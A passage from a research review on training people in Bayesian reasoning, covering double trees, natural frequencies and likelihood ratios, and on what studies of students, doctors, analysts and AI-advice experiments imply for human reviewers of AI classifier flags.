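People who have learned to convert percentages into counts still do better when somebody else has done the conversion. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, taught a one-hour class to 577 medical students in their fifth and final undergraduate year. After a five-minute introduction, an instructor spent five minutes showing how to turn percentages into a tree of counts. The students then spent 30 minutes in groups of four working out what the results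 of real medical tests meant, and 20 minutes discussing their answers.

The students answered the same two questions immediately before and after the class. One used percentages about poisonous mushrooms, and the other used counts of men in a choir.

| Question | Correct before the class | Correct after the class |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages (mushrooms) | 36% | 64% |
| Counts (choir) | 68% | 89% |

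Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer concluded that training improves people's answers more than giving them natural frequencies does. Feufel and colleagues did not find this. Students who had taken the class and received percentages did about as well (64%) as students who had not yet taken it and received counts (68%). Students who had taken the class and received counts did best. A company that trains its reviewers could also put counts on the review screen, which would cost little and save reviewers from converting percentages themselves.

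The comparison between the two formats is weaker than the table suggests, because the questions differed in other ways. In the choir question, half of the town belonged to the choir, so nobody had to cope with a low base rate. In the mushroom question, 20% of mushrooms are red, and the probability of being poisonous is 20% for a red mushroom and 5% for any other. Of 100 mushrooms, 4 of the 20 red ones and 4 of the 80 others are poisonous, so the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red is 50%. Some of the 36% who were right before the class may have been lucky, because 50% is a natural guess and also appears in the question as the share of mushrooms that are brown.

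The study also had no untrained group. Feufel and colleagues think it implausible that seeing two questions once could explain the improvement, and they point out that 173 students improved on the mushroom question while only 8 got worse. This makes random variation an unlikely explanation but does not rule out practice. In Steib and colleagues' trial, students who took no course still improved by 11 percentage points between two tests on the same day. If practice had a similar effect here, it would account for less than half of the 28-point rise on the mushroom question.

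### How to draw a double tree

The best course in Steib and colleagues' trial taught students to draw a double tree. An ordinary tree diagram starts with everyone at the top, divides them by whether they have the condition, and then divides each group by test result. A double tree adds an upside-down tree underneath, which regroups everyone by test result.

One question that law students answered after the course was about facial-recognition software that looks for banned football fans. The base rate is 0.5%, and the software sets off an alarm for 80% of banned fans and 1% of other fans. The students had to work out the probability that a fan who triggers the alarm is banned, which takes three steps with a double tree.

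1. Draw the empty tree and write the percentages on its upper branches. The first two branches are 0.5% (banned) and 99.5% (not banned). Below "banned" are 80% (alarm) and 20% (no alarm), and below "not banned" are 1% and 99%.
2. Imagine a convenient number of fans and fill in the counts. With 100,000 fans, every count is a whole number, while 10,000 would give 99.5 false alarms.
3. Divide the number of banned fans who trigger the alarm by the number of all fans who trigger it.

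The completed tree has five levels:

| Level of the tree | Counts |
|---|---|
| All fans | 100,000 |
| By status | 500 banned; 99,500 not banned |
| By status and alarm | 400 banned, alarm; 100 banned, no alarm; 995 not banned, alarm; 98,505 not banned, no alarm |
| By alarm | 1,395 alarm; 98,605 no alarm |
| All fans | 100,000 |

The answer is 400 ÷ 1,395, or 28.67%. An ordinary tree stops at the third level, where the two groups that trigger the alarm are on different branches, and a student has to remember to add them. A double tree also shows their total, 1,395. Büchter, Steib and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Visualisations for Bayesian Problems According to Multimedia Principles*, argue that a diagram should show both parts of the calculation, which here are multiplying down the branches and adding the two groups.

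The tree does not show the likelihood ratio, but it is easy to calculate by dividing the true-positive rate of 80% by the false-positive rate of 1%, which gives 80. The prior odds are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199, so the posterior odds are 80 to 199, which is again a probability of 28.67%. The same odds appear in the third level of the tree as 400 to 995.

### Four courses and an untrained group

Steib and colleagues recruited 255 law students and 260 medical students and randomly divided each subject among five groups, so that each group had 103 people. Four groups took a course:

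- **Double tree**, using natural frequencies.
- **Unit square**, also using natural frequencies. Students divide a square into two columns whose widths match the base rate, then divide each column by the test result. The areas of the four resulting rectangles show how common each combination is.
- **Natural frequencies only**, with no diagram.
- **Probability tree**, the ordinary tree diagram from school textbooks, with percentages and no counts.

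The fifth group took no course. The same team had developed the courses earlier. *How to Train Novices in Bayesian Reasoning* (Büchter, Eichler and colleagues, 2022) describes a first evaluation in which law and medical students improved and found the courses relevant to their professions.

In the trial, each course introduced the technical terms, worked through a general example in three steps, and ended with an exercise and individual feedback. Students took one test before the course, one after it on the same day, and one about eight weeks later. They could make notes on paper, but the questions gave only percentages, so anyone who wanted a tree diagram had to draw it from memory. An answer counted as correct if it was within half a percentage point of the right one.

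Steib and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores. For a student with average mathematics grades, it estimates that 15% of answers were correct before the course and that the score then rose by these amounts:

| Course | Gain on the same day | Gain after about eight weeks | Advantage over no course, same day | Advantage over no course, eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree | 57 points | 42 points | 46 points | 32 points |
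| Probability tree | 43 | 23 | 32 | 13 |
| Natural frequencies only | 41 | 19 | 30 | 9 |
| Unit square | 39 | 18 | 28 | 8 |
| No course | 11 | 10 | | |

Results for the course on natural frequencies alone looked good on the day it was taught. But students who had taken no course also improved, perhaps because two of the questions appeared in every test, so the difference between the groups is a fairer measure. That difference fell from 30 points to 9 in eight weeks. On a six-question test, 9 points is about half a question. Given the standard error, the true advantage after eight weeks could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points.

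After eight weeks, the double tree kept about 70% of its advantage, and students taught with it still got nearly two more answers out of six right than students who had taken no course. Even so, the model's estimate for this group, which had taken the best course, was only 57% correct.

The probability tree did at least as well as natural frequencies alone, both on the day of training and eight weeks later, which is hard to explain if frequencies are what make the training work. Earlier experiments had found that the benefits of training with frequencies lasted longer. Steib and colleagues suggest that the diagram made the difference, or that experienced teachers had helped to design an unusually good version of the school lesson. The result also fits Sirota and colleagues' explanation, because a probability tree shows nested groups without using counts. Most of the students in this trial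 probably knew the diagram from school, whereas Ruscio's students had to remember a formula.

### What students remembered how to draw

The students' notes help explain why the effects of some courses faded. Steib and colleagues checked which diagram, if any, each student had drawn for each question.

| Course | Drew the diagram on the same day | Drew it after about eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree | 79% | 50% |
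| Unit square | 58% | 22% |
| Probability tree | 86% | 78% |

*Training Bayesianischen Denkens* (Eichler, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) reports that most students could not recall exactly how to construct the unit square. The square also works poorly for rare events. If it is 10 centimetres wide, the column for banned fans in the facial-recognition question is half a millimetre wide, and the column for harmful conversations in the running example, at 1 in 1,000, is a tenth of a millimetre wide. The unit square may still be useful where the condition is common. An earlier paper-based course, which worked with higher base rates and used counts while students were drawing the square, raised scores from about 10% to between 80% and 90%.

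Students taught the probability tree remembered how to draw it, but their scores still fell. They evidently had trouble knowing which branches to combine, which the diagram doesn't show. The double tree was harder to remember, and another 10% of its group drew it with percentages instead of counts at the last test, but for those who could still draw it, the diagram included the total they needed. This explanation is a plausible reading of the notes, but the trial didn't test it, and students who remembered the diagram may also have been more able.

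The diagrams also helped with one form of base-rate neglect. Before the course, students sometimes gave the true-positive rate as the answer, which in the facial-recognition question would be 80% instead of 28.67%. On the day of the course, all three versions with a diagram reduced this mistake more than the version without one. Without a diagram, the mistake declined about as much as it did with no course. A course for reviewers should therefore check for this error separately, because overall scores could improve while it persists.

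### The part played by mathematics

Students with better school mathematics grades started with higher scores and, in most groups, learned more. Before the course, students whose grades were one standard deviation higher (about three grade points on a scale of 0 to 15) scored 5 percentage points higher. After the unit-square course, the estimated same-day gain was 49 percentage points for students with grades one standard deviation above the average and 29 for those one standard deviation below it. After the double-tree course, it was 57 percentage points for both.

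Steib and colleagues conclude from this that the double tree suits people at every level of mathematics. The claim holds for the test on the same day, and they limit it to that test in their detailed discussion. Eight weeks later, the estimates look different. These are the scores that the model's coefficients imply:

| Estimated share correct after about eight weeks | Weaker grades | Average grades | Stronger grades |
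|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree | 43% | 57% | 71% |
| Probability tree | 24% | 38% | 52% |
| Natural frequencies only | 23% | 34% | 45% |
| Unit square | 20% | 33% | 46% |
| No course | 19% | 25% | 31% |

"Weaker" and "stronger" here mean one standard deviation below and above the average. The double tree no longer worked equally well for everyone, but it was still the best course at each level. Students with weaker grades who had learned it scored about as well as students with stronger grades who had learned natural frequencies alone. For the weaker students, the other three courses had almost no lasting effect, with estimates only 1 to 5 points above those for no course. These figures are rough, because the effect of grades did not differ reliably between the courses at eight weeks. Even so, choosing a course by its average result is risky, since reviewers hired without a mathematics test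 will include people like the weaker students.

Medical students did much better than law students throughout. Steib and colleagues rule out harder questions as the cause, since each group did about as well on the other subject's questions as on its own. They attribute the gap largely to mathematics grades, which averaged 12.7 for medical students and 9.7 for law students. But in their model, grades appear to explain only a small part of the gap, since a three-point difference in grades corresponds to about 5 percentage points on the first test. The starting score of 15% has a standard error of 11 points, which is very large for a study of 515 people and arises because the score averages over just two subjects, law and medicine. It implies a gap of roughly 20 points between law and medical students with the same grades. Medical students may have been more familiar with the idea of a test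 that is sometimes wrong, or may have differed in some way that school grades do not capture.

The gap also affects which course to choose. When Steib and colleagues analysed the subjects separately, law students who had learned natural frequencies alone did not do measurably better after eight weeks than law students who had taken no course. Nor did medical students who had learned the unit square do measurably better than medical students who had taken no course. The double tree is the only course with a large lasting advantage in the combined results, and a company whose reviewers come from many backgrounds has more reason to rely on it than a medical school does.

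### Transfer to new problems and changed numbers

The questions on the other subject also tested transfer. Law students who had practised on a breathalyser problem could interpret a Covid antibody test about as well as a paternity test. The students could also work out the probability that a person with a negative result does not have the condition about as often as they could answer the main question, although the worked example and the exercise had not shown them how. Steib and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had understood the method and were not just repeating a procedure. The evidence is a little thin, because that question was the same in all three tests and every problem had the same structure, with one condition, one test and three percentages.

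A harder kind of transfer is predicting how the answer changes when one of the numbers does. Reviewers face this whenever they move from one stream of conversations to another. The 515 students also received training in this, and *How to understand covariation in Bayesian reasoning situations* (Binder, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary results. Videos and diagrams with sliders showed how changing the base rate or either error rate altered the counts. In the tests, students had to say whether the positive predictive value would fall, stay the same or rise, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

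| What changed | Group | Before | Same day | 8 to 10 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Any course | 41.7% | 68.9% | 61.9% |
| Base rate | No course | 40.8% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| False-positive rate | Any course | 65.8% | 78.9% | 74.8% |
| False-positive rate | No course | 66.0% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| True-positive rate | Any course | 68.0% | 79.4% | 76.9% |
| True-positive rate | No course | 70.9% | 73.8% | 79.6% |

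Most students already knew that a test with fewer false positives gives more trustworthy positive results, and the courses improved their understanding of this no more than practice did. Far fewer realised that a positive result is less trustworthy when the condition is rarer. Students who took a course improved on this question by about 16 points more than the others on the day of the course, and by about 12 points more at the last test.

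The only one of these three skills that improved is also the one reviewers need most, because the base rate can differ fiftyfold between two streams while the classifier stays the same. But the improvement was modest. Two months after taking a course, more than a third of students still could not say which way the answer would move when a number changed. Eichler and colleagues are also dissatisfied with this part of the training. In a follow-up project for schools, they are adding a separate lesson on changed numbers after students have learned the basic calculation, and comparing eight conditions instead of five.

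### What the students did not have to do

Every question gave students the three numbers they needed. Reviewers first have to find a base rate and decide whether the measured error rates apply to their own traffic. A double tree gives a precise answer even when its inputs are wrong, and none of these courses taught people to question the inputs.

The scoring was stricter than a reviewer's work requires. In the facial-recognition question, answers of 30% and 80% were both marked wrong, although 30% would do no harm in practice and 80% could get someone who is probably innocent accused of being a banned fan. The published scores therefore understate how many students came close enough to be useful, and they do not separate small errors from dangerous ones. A test for reviewers could accept any answer that leads to the right decision and count large overestimates separately.

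It is also unclear how well the skill would carry over to likelihood ratios. Someone who has learned the double tree can use it with a ratio of 80 by filling in invented rates, such as 80% and 1%, because any pair with that ratio gives the same posterior odds. But students would have to know they can do this, and nobody has taught it in a trial. Practice with one format might even make another harder to use, as the weak evidence from Schulz and colleagues' more experienced students suggested.

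Steib and colleagues note that their results apply only to problems with two possible conditions and a single test with two possible results. A reviewer may instead see a score in one of several bands, or flags from two classifiers that make some of the same mistakes. A reviewer can use a double tree for a second flag by drawing a new tree for the conversations that the first classifier flagged, using the second classifier's error rates on those conversations.

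The students answered a handful of questions in a laboratory, with time to draw and nothing at stake. Reviewers decide on one flagged case after another, and most would not draw a tree for each. They would need only one tree for each classifier and stream, because it gives the starting probability for every flag that looks the same on the screen. That could make the method more practical at work than in an exam, and regular use might slow the forgetting. The trials did not examine either possibility, because they ended when the students had calculated a percentage, and the students never had to dismiss a case, escalate it or ban anyone.

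## Studies of doctors, legal professionals and analysts

Although doctors regularly interpret test results, most misjudge the chance of disease when given the base rate and the test's error rates. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies of doctors, other health professionals and students. In the 13 studies that reported how many participants found the right probability after a test, the share ranged from 0% to 61%. Short training seems to help professionals and trainees, but the measured gains are mostly small, and the largest come from a study with no untrained comparison group.

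### Too high after a positive result

Researchers often ask doctors how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. They tell the doctors that one woman in 100 has cancer, and that a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The correct answer is 7.8%. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, recount a 1982 study by Eddy in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%.

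An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so a doctor who gives this answer is treating the mammogram as if its likelihood ratio were 297, when it is about 8. Jurors erred in the other direction, often treating a ratio of 1 million as if it were below 10. Whiting and colleagues point to older research in which people updated too little on strong evidence and too much on weak evidence. The doctors' errors are consistent with this pattern, since most of their questions combined a rare disease with a moderately accurate test.

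A simpler explanation for the mammogram answers is that doctors copied the true-positive rate of 80% or lowered it a little, as some students did in other trials. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, argues that confusing this rate with the chance of cancer explains Eddy's results better than neglect of the base rate does. If Mandel is right, telling such a doctor to trust the test less would be the wrong lesson, because the doctor needs to learn that the 80% is a share of women with cancer, not of women with positive results.

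Hoffrage and colleagues describe 24 experienced physicians, including some department heads, who estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive stool test. The base rate was 0.3%, the true-positive rate 50% and the false-positive rate 3%, which gives a correct answer of about 5%. The physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%, so copying one of the given percentages can't explain every wrong answer. Only one of the 24 came close to the correct answer, but 16 of another 24 found it when they saw the same facts as natural frequencies.

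Researchers have studied negative results less. In the one experiment that asked only about a negative result, 56% of participants thought disease was more likely after the result than before it. A reviewer who made this mistake would grow more suspicious of a conversation because the classifier had not flagged it.

Whiting and colleagues did not grade the quality of the 24 studies, most of which tested a single group. In some studies, up to 40% of participants gave no answer. The range from 0% to 61% therefore probably reflects differences in the questions and testing conditions as well as in the doctors.

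### What doctors do with a likelihood ratio

Few doctors are familiar with likelihood ratios. In one study in the review, 17% of health professionals could define the likelihood ratio of a positive test, while 76% could define the true-positive rate. In another, fewer than 1% of doctors said they knew and used likelihood ratios. Doctors also overestimate how well they understand the more familiar measures. Of 50 general practitioners, 13 said they understood these measures, but only one of the 13 could define any of them when interviewers asked.

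Six studies tested whether a likelihood ratio helps health professionals estimate the chance of disease. Three found more correct answers with the ratio than with the test's error rates, two found fewer, and one found similarly poor answers with both. The review's abstract reports three studies in favor of the ratio and three against, which seems to count the tie as a loss. Describing the ratio in words does not explain the difference, because both successful and unsuccessful studies did so. One of the successful versions sorted tests into five categories, from "quite useless" to "very strong". Similar phrases led mock jurors to treat weak evidence for a conclusion as evidence against it, but here the phrases described the test rather than the support for a conclusion, which may be less confusing.

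Pictures of the ratio worked better. One showed a row of five circles, with more filled in for a stronger result. Another was a graph for converting the probability before the test into the probability after it. Both improved doctors' estimates. The graph does much the same job as the conversion chart that did not influence jurors, but the doctors only had to calculate a probability.

Doctors also benefit from seeing counts. Hoffrage and colleagues report that among 160 gynecologists, correct answers rose from 21% with probabilities to 87% with natural frequencies. A randomized trial in Whiting and colleagues' review tested counts and pictures together:

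| Format | Correct estimates |
|---|---|
| Probabilities alone | 23% |
| Natural frequencies alone | 48% |
| Probabilities with a picture | 68% |
| Natural frequencies with a picture | 73% |

Adding a picture to percentages helped more than converting them to counts, which fits the success of the probability tree in the short courses.

A likelihood ratio may still help some people who struggle with counts. In Schulz and colleagues' trial, about 10% of the students found the right answer after one positive test when they saw odds and a ratio, but not when they saw counts. Some of them may have just made a mistake with the counts, but the result is a reason to show both formats on a review screen.

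### Teaching that takes an hour or less

Three studies tested brief training on people who do this or similar work. Brush, Lee and colleagues taught medical students (*Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods*, 2019), and Mandel taught trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. Chang, Chen and colleagues trained volunteers who forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community (*Developing expert political judgment*, 2016).

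| | Participants | Training | Comparison | Delay before testing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brush and colleagues | 61 medical students | 18-minute video | 27 practice cases, or a short reading | 1 to 3 days | Average error of 0.4 points, against 3.5 and 4.3 |
| Mandel | 43 trainee analysts | One classroom tutorial | The same people beforehand | None | 83% gave consistent probabilities throughout, up from 54% |
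| Chang and colleagues | 213 to 399 forecasters a year | Under an hour | Randomly chosen untrained forecasters | Up to nine months | Forecasting scores 6% to 12% better |

#### Medical students and a video

One group of students watched Brush and colleagues' video, which taught them to start from the probability before a diagnostic test and explained how base rates, error rates and likelihood ratios should guide their adjustment of it. A second group worked through 27 cases and learned the most likely diagnosis in each. A third read briefly about the same diseases. In the assessment, students read a new case, estimated the probability of the diagnosis, saw a test result and estimated again. The researchers then compared each change with the change Bayes' theorem required, given the student's first estimate.

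The video group came closest, but during the test it was also the only group that saw the error rates and likelihood ratios of the medical tests. The others had to guess how informative a chest X-ray is. The gain might come from the video, the figures or both. To tell, the study would have needed a group that received the figures without the video.

This problem also weakens the evidence that students could apply the lesson to a new disease. On pneumonia, which was not covered in the learning phase, the video group's average change was 2.0 points too large, while the reading-only group's was 7.9 points too small. The groups did not differ reliably on the three diseases from the learning phase. Brush and colleagues see tentative signs of transfer, but students would also need the figures most when a diagnosis is unfamiliar.

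The average error of 0.4 points makes the video look more effective than it was. Students who saw it moved 1.2 points too little on the 12 familiar cases and 2.0 points too far on the 4 new ones, so the errors partly cancel. Without this cancelling, the average is 1.4 points, still well below the other groups' 3.5 and 4.3. Errors also cancel between students. If half a class overshot by 20 points and the other half undershot by 20, the average error would be zero.

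For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the finding that most surprised Brush and colleagues, that even untaught students were only about 4 points off on average. They suggest that doctors' well-known failures came from unrepresentative questions about screening, where the disease is so rare that most positive results are false. This does little to reassure us about reviewers, because a classifier that scans all of a company's traffic is a screening test, and the harm it is meant to detect is usually rare.

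#### Intelligence trainees and a tree

Mandel's tutorial showed trainees how to turn percentages into a tree of counts, mostly with examples about detecting insurgents. Trainees solved eight problems before and after the tutorial about a person who belonged to either Group A or Group B. In one, the person had an attribute found in 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B. The right answers are a 95% chance of Group A and a 5% chance of Group B. Trainees who copied the percentages would answer 42% and 2%, which add up to 44% instead of 100%.

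On average, the trainees' two answers added up to 91% before the tutorial and 99% after it. The tutorial told them that the two must add up to 100%, so someone who remembered only this could achieve the same improvement by writing down any first number and subtracting it from 100%. The trainees evidently learned more, since their individual estimates also moved closer to the correct ones, mainly for the likelier group.

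After giving their two probabilities, they had to choose a group. Before the tutorial, only 53% always chose the group they had just rated as more likely. Afterwards 83% did, although the tutorial never mentioned choices. Reviewers could make the same sort of error by writing down a low probability of harm and then escalating the case as if they had written a high one, or the reverse. (Escalating at a low probability can be right when a miss would be very costly, so a trainer would have to ask for the reason.)

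Mandel's study provides limited evidence for a company that trains reviewers. It had no untrained group, and the trainees had just practised on eight matching problems. The base rate was also 50% in every problem, so a trainee who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would get full marks. The attribute in the example has a likelihood ratio of 21, so the correct answer at that base rate is 95%. If 1 person in 1,000 belonged to Group A, the correct answer would be about 2%, and the test doesn't show whether the trainees would have noticed the difference.

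Mandel adds that Bayes' theorem is of limited use to analysts for now, because they seldom have numbers for the uncertainty of their evidence. Their usual training warns them against biases or teaches structured techniques that few researchers have tested. One such technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, lists hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows. In a study of 161 people, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that this layout did not reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but that swapping the rows and columns did.

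#### Forecasters over nine months

Chang and colleagues have the best evidence that the effects of a short lesson can last. In each of four years, forecasters chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date, and could revise their probabilities until the answer was known. The training covered base rates, how much to adjust a forecast for new evidence, averaging, common biases and, in later years, politics.

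The researchers used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. In the second year, the one with the largest gain, trained forecasters averaged 0.34 and untrained ones 0.39. A person who gave the same probability to every true outcome would score 0.34 by giving 59% and 0.39 by giving 56%.

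This is a small gain, but the trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament. Steib and colleagues' best course had a much larger effect after eight weeks, but on questions that supplied every number. The forecasters had to find their own base rates and decide how much weight to give each piece of news, which is closer to what reviewers do.

It is less clear that learning about probability caused the gain. In the first year, a separate group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. This group scored 11% better than untrained forecasters, while the group that learned about probability scored 10% better. Both lessons warned about biases, and perhaps either one just made people more careful. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts in the fourth year were more accurate when forecasters explained them by comparison with similar past events, which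 is a way of using a base rate. But forecasters chose when to use this method and may have used it on easier questions.

#### Harder problems

All three of these studies tested judgements about a single piece of evidence or left the evidence unspecified. Hoffrage and colleagues gave people a short lesson on problems with one test and two possible results, then set them harder problems. People answered correctly 40% of the time when a test had three possible results and 81% when there were two tests. Reviewers face the first kind of problem when a classifier reports score bands, and the second when two classifiers flag the same conversation.

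The 81% is far higher than the 4.9% of untrained students in Schulz and colleagues' study who solved a two-test problem with natural frequencies. Much of that gap may come from differences in the questions, since Schulz and colleagues note that earlier studies of two tests supplied the counts that their own students had to calculate.

### What years on the job teach

Experience alone does not seem to improve the calculation. Two studies in Whiting and colleagues' review found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors, and a third found no effect of age. In a fourth, 29% of newly qualified doctors estimated the probability accurately, compared with 15% of more experienced ones. Doctors with research experience did better in two studies, although people who are good with numbers may be more likely to go into research. Mandel found no reliable link between the level of trainees'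 courses and the size of their errors, but a study of only 43 people could have missed a moderate benefit.

Legal professionals provide the most encouraging result. In 1998, Taroni and Aitken showed people 12 excerpts from the transcripts of real cases and asked whether each interpreted the evidence correctly. Three contained the prosecutor's fallacy. Morrison and colleagues give the shares of answers that accepted these three as correct:

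| Group | Accepted the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Forensic-medicine students | 69% |
| Forensic-science students | 32% |
| Criminal-justice professionals | 15% |

In Bali and colleagues' experiment, 74% of the laypeople who had read a random match probability failed to reject a fallacious statement. The professionals did much better, though they judged different statements. They may have learned to recognise the fallacy at work or in training, or they may be more suspicious of statements about evidence. A group that rejected most statements, true or false, would also score well on these three. Morrison and colleagues warn that the task may have produced many of the errors, as in the jury experiments that asked people to judge sentences. All the excerpts used random match probabilities, so the results do not show how professionals handle a likelihood ratio.

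Experts who produce evidence can misjudge its strength too. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes one pair of photographs for which most face examiners reported "strong support" for a match. The calculated likelihood ratio was about 27, but on a widely used European scale, "strong support" starts at 10,000.

Many examiners also have little idea of their own error rates. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (2022) summarises a survey of 183 forensic examiners in which some thought a false positive was impossible, while others put the rate for pattern evidence such as fingerprints as high as 50%. A false positive rate of zero implies an infinite likelihood ratio, while a rate of 50% implies a ratio of at most 2. When asked for a source, 79% could not name one.

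Training and experience may also fail to protect people from the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (2022) reports that 116 forensic science trainees were as prone to it as novices, even when instructed to compare the prints feature by feature. It also cites research in which medical students and qualified doctors were equally susceptible when looking for cancer. This effect differs from base-rate neglect, because a reviewer who knows that 8% of flagged conversations are harmful could still miss one after reading forty harmless ones.

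People can learn probabilities from practice if they see the outcomes. Hoffrage and colleagues contrast exam-style questions with research in which people and animals observe events one at a time and come close to the answers Bayes' theorem gives, without knowing the theorem. A reviewer who read all 1,089 flagged conversations in the running example and learned whether each was harmful would see, without calculating, that about one in twelve was. But that rate would no longer apply once the reviewer moved to the stream where 83% of flags are correct.

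Feedback has to address the skill being taught, and there has to be enough of it. Students who worked through Brush and colleagues' 27 practice cases learned the likely diagnosis but not how far the test result should have changed their probability estimates, and they did no better than students who had only read about the diseases. Forecasters who returned for another tournament did not reliably beat newcomers. In all four years, forecasters who revised their forecasts on each question more often were more accurate, but they may also have been keener or better informed.

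### How closely these groups resemble reviewers

Like people who review AI flags, doctors and intelligence analysts judge one case after another, often quickly, and are accountable for the result. The studies mostly lacked these conditions. Most studies in Whiting and colleagues' review used questionnaires, and only three used simulated patients. Mandel's trainees had about 15 minutes for eight problems, and no operation depended on their answers. Professionals might take more care over a real case, or they might have less time to do so.

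Whether reviewers keep using a method at work could depend on how long it takes. Brush and colleagues' video group took about 25 seconds per test case, and the other two groups took 11 or 12. At those rates, a queue of 1,089 flags would take more than seven hours instead of about three and a half, not counting the time to read full conversations. Reusing one tree for each classifier and stream would avoid most of the extra time.

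Reviewers also work in less helpful conditions than these groups. A doctor usually orders a test because a patient has symptoms, which make the disease much more likely than it would be in a screening programme. Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, and in Chang and colleagues' tournaments they could see their scores and ranks. Reviewers may never find out whether they were right to dismiss a flag or ban an account. The error rates of medical tests also tend to stay the same for years, while a developer can change a classifier's threshold overnight, which changes the likelihood ratio.

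## Experiments on people working with AI advice and automated alarms

No published experiment appears to have trained content moderators, AI auditors or safety reviewers to interpret a classifier's scores. Researchers who study moderation usually change what moderators see or which cases they handle. In *BiasX* (2023), crowdworkers acting as moderators judged 30 posts for toxicity, some of them with the help of explanations of the social biases a post implied. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), crowdworkers decided when to leave moderation to a toxicity model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used an AI's rating when its confidence was high and people's ratings for the rest. None of these designs requires teaching people what a score means.

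The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people received AI advice on diseases, exam-style questions, maths puzzles or possible lies. Like reviewers, they could examine the case themselves as well as see the AI's answer. They seldom did better than the AI alone, and a general lesson about AI could make them reject good advice along with bad.

### Probability, reliance and decisions

The trials of short courses mostly measured whether students calculated the right probability. A reviewer also needs to rely on the classifier appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The most important outcome is whether the final decision is correct. Training can improve one of these three outcomes without improving the others.

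Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,089 flagged conversations in the running example. From reading alone, the reviewer recognises 80% of the 90 harmful conversations and wrongly judges 10% of the 999 harmless ones to be harmful. That makes 72 correct escalations, 18 misses and about 100 false alarms. The reviewer had assumed that a flag meant a 90% probability of harm, but a course then teaches them that it means 8%. If the reviewer judges each conversation by its content, these numbers stay the same. If the reviewer starts skimming because most flags are false, and recognises only 60% of the harmful conversations, the misses double to 36, even though the reviewer's probability is now correct.

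The probability is most useful when a conversation is ambiguous. If its contents are equally common among harmful and harmless flagged conversations, reading it doesn't change the probability of harm given the flag. That probability is 8% in the stream where 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful and 83% in the stream where 1 in 20 is, so a reviewer who knows it might dismiss the conversation in the first and escalate it in the second. The comparison has to be among flagged conversations because the flag is already based on the same words. If violent language triggered the flag, a reviewer who treats that language as new evidence counts it twice.

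Appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. The students rejected the wrong advice 69 times out of 144, but found the right answer in only 22 of those 69 cases. A reviewer choosing only between "harmful" and "harmless" doesn't have this problem, since rejecting the wrong verdict leaves the right one. But a reviewer who correctly overrules a classifier's "harmless" verdict could still choose wrongly between a warning, a ban and a call to the police.

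Reviewers may lack something other than knowledge. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that, besides knowledge, a person overseeing an AI system needs the power to change the outcome, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. Their example is someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A lesson on likelihood ratios would not help that person stay alert. They also describe the evidence on training people for oversight as inconsistent.

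### When an AI keeps predicting a rare disease

The experiment most closely related to base rates is *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). In it, 46 British adults decided from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease, influenza as common and dengue as very rare in Europe. For each patient, participants gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own.

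Each participant worked with two AI models, seeing 60 patients with each. Von Felten and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, so the second model diagnosed dengue far too often. To make the models comparable, they selected patients so that each model was right exactly half the time.

They measured reliance only where the participant's first answer and the AI's advice differed in a revealing way:

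relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct one ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

A perfect participant would score 100% on both. Cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start do not count, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

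| Average across participants | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

With the dengue-heavy model, people were better at resisting wrong advice but rejected nearly all the advice that would have corrected them. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the model's bias and stopped trusting it. Participants may instead have taken the base rate seriously. They had just read in the instructions that dengue was very rare, which would have made them reluctant to accept that diagnosis, yet much of this model's correct advice was presumably "dengue". Their reluctance would then have counted as a failure on the reliance measure.

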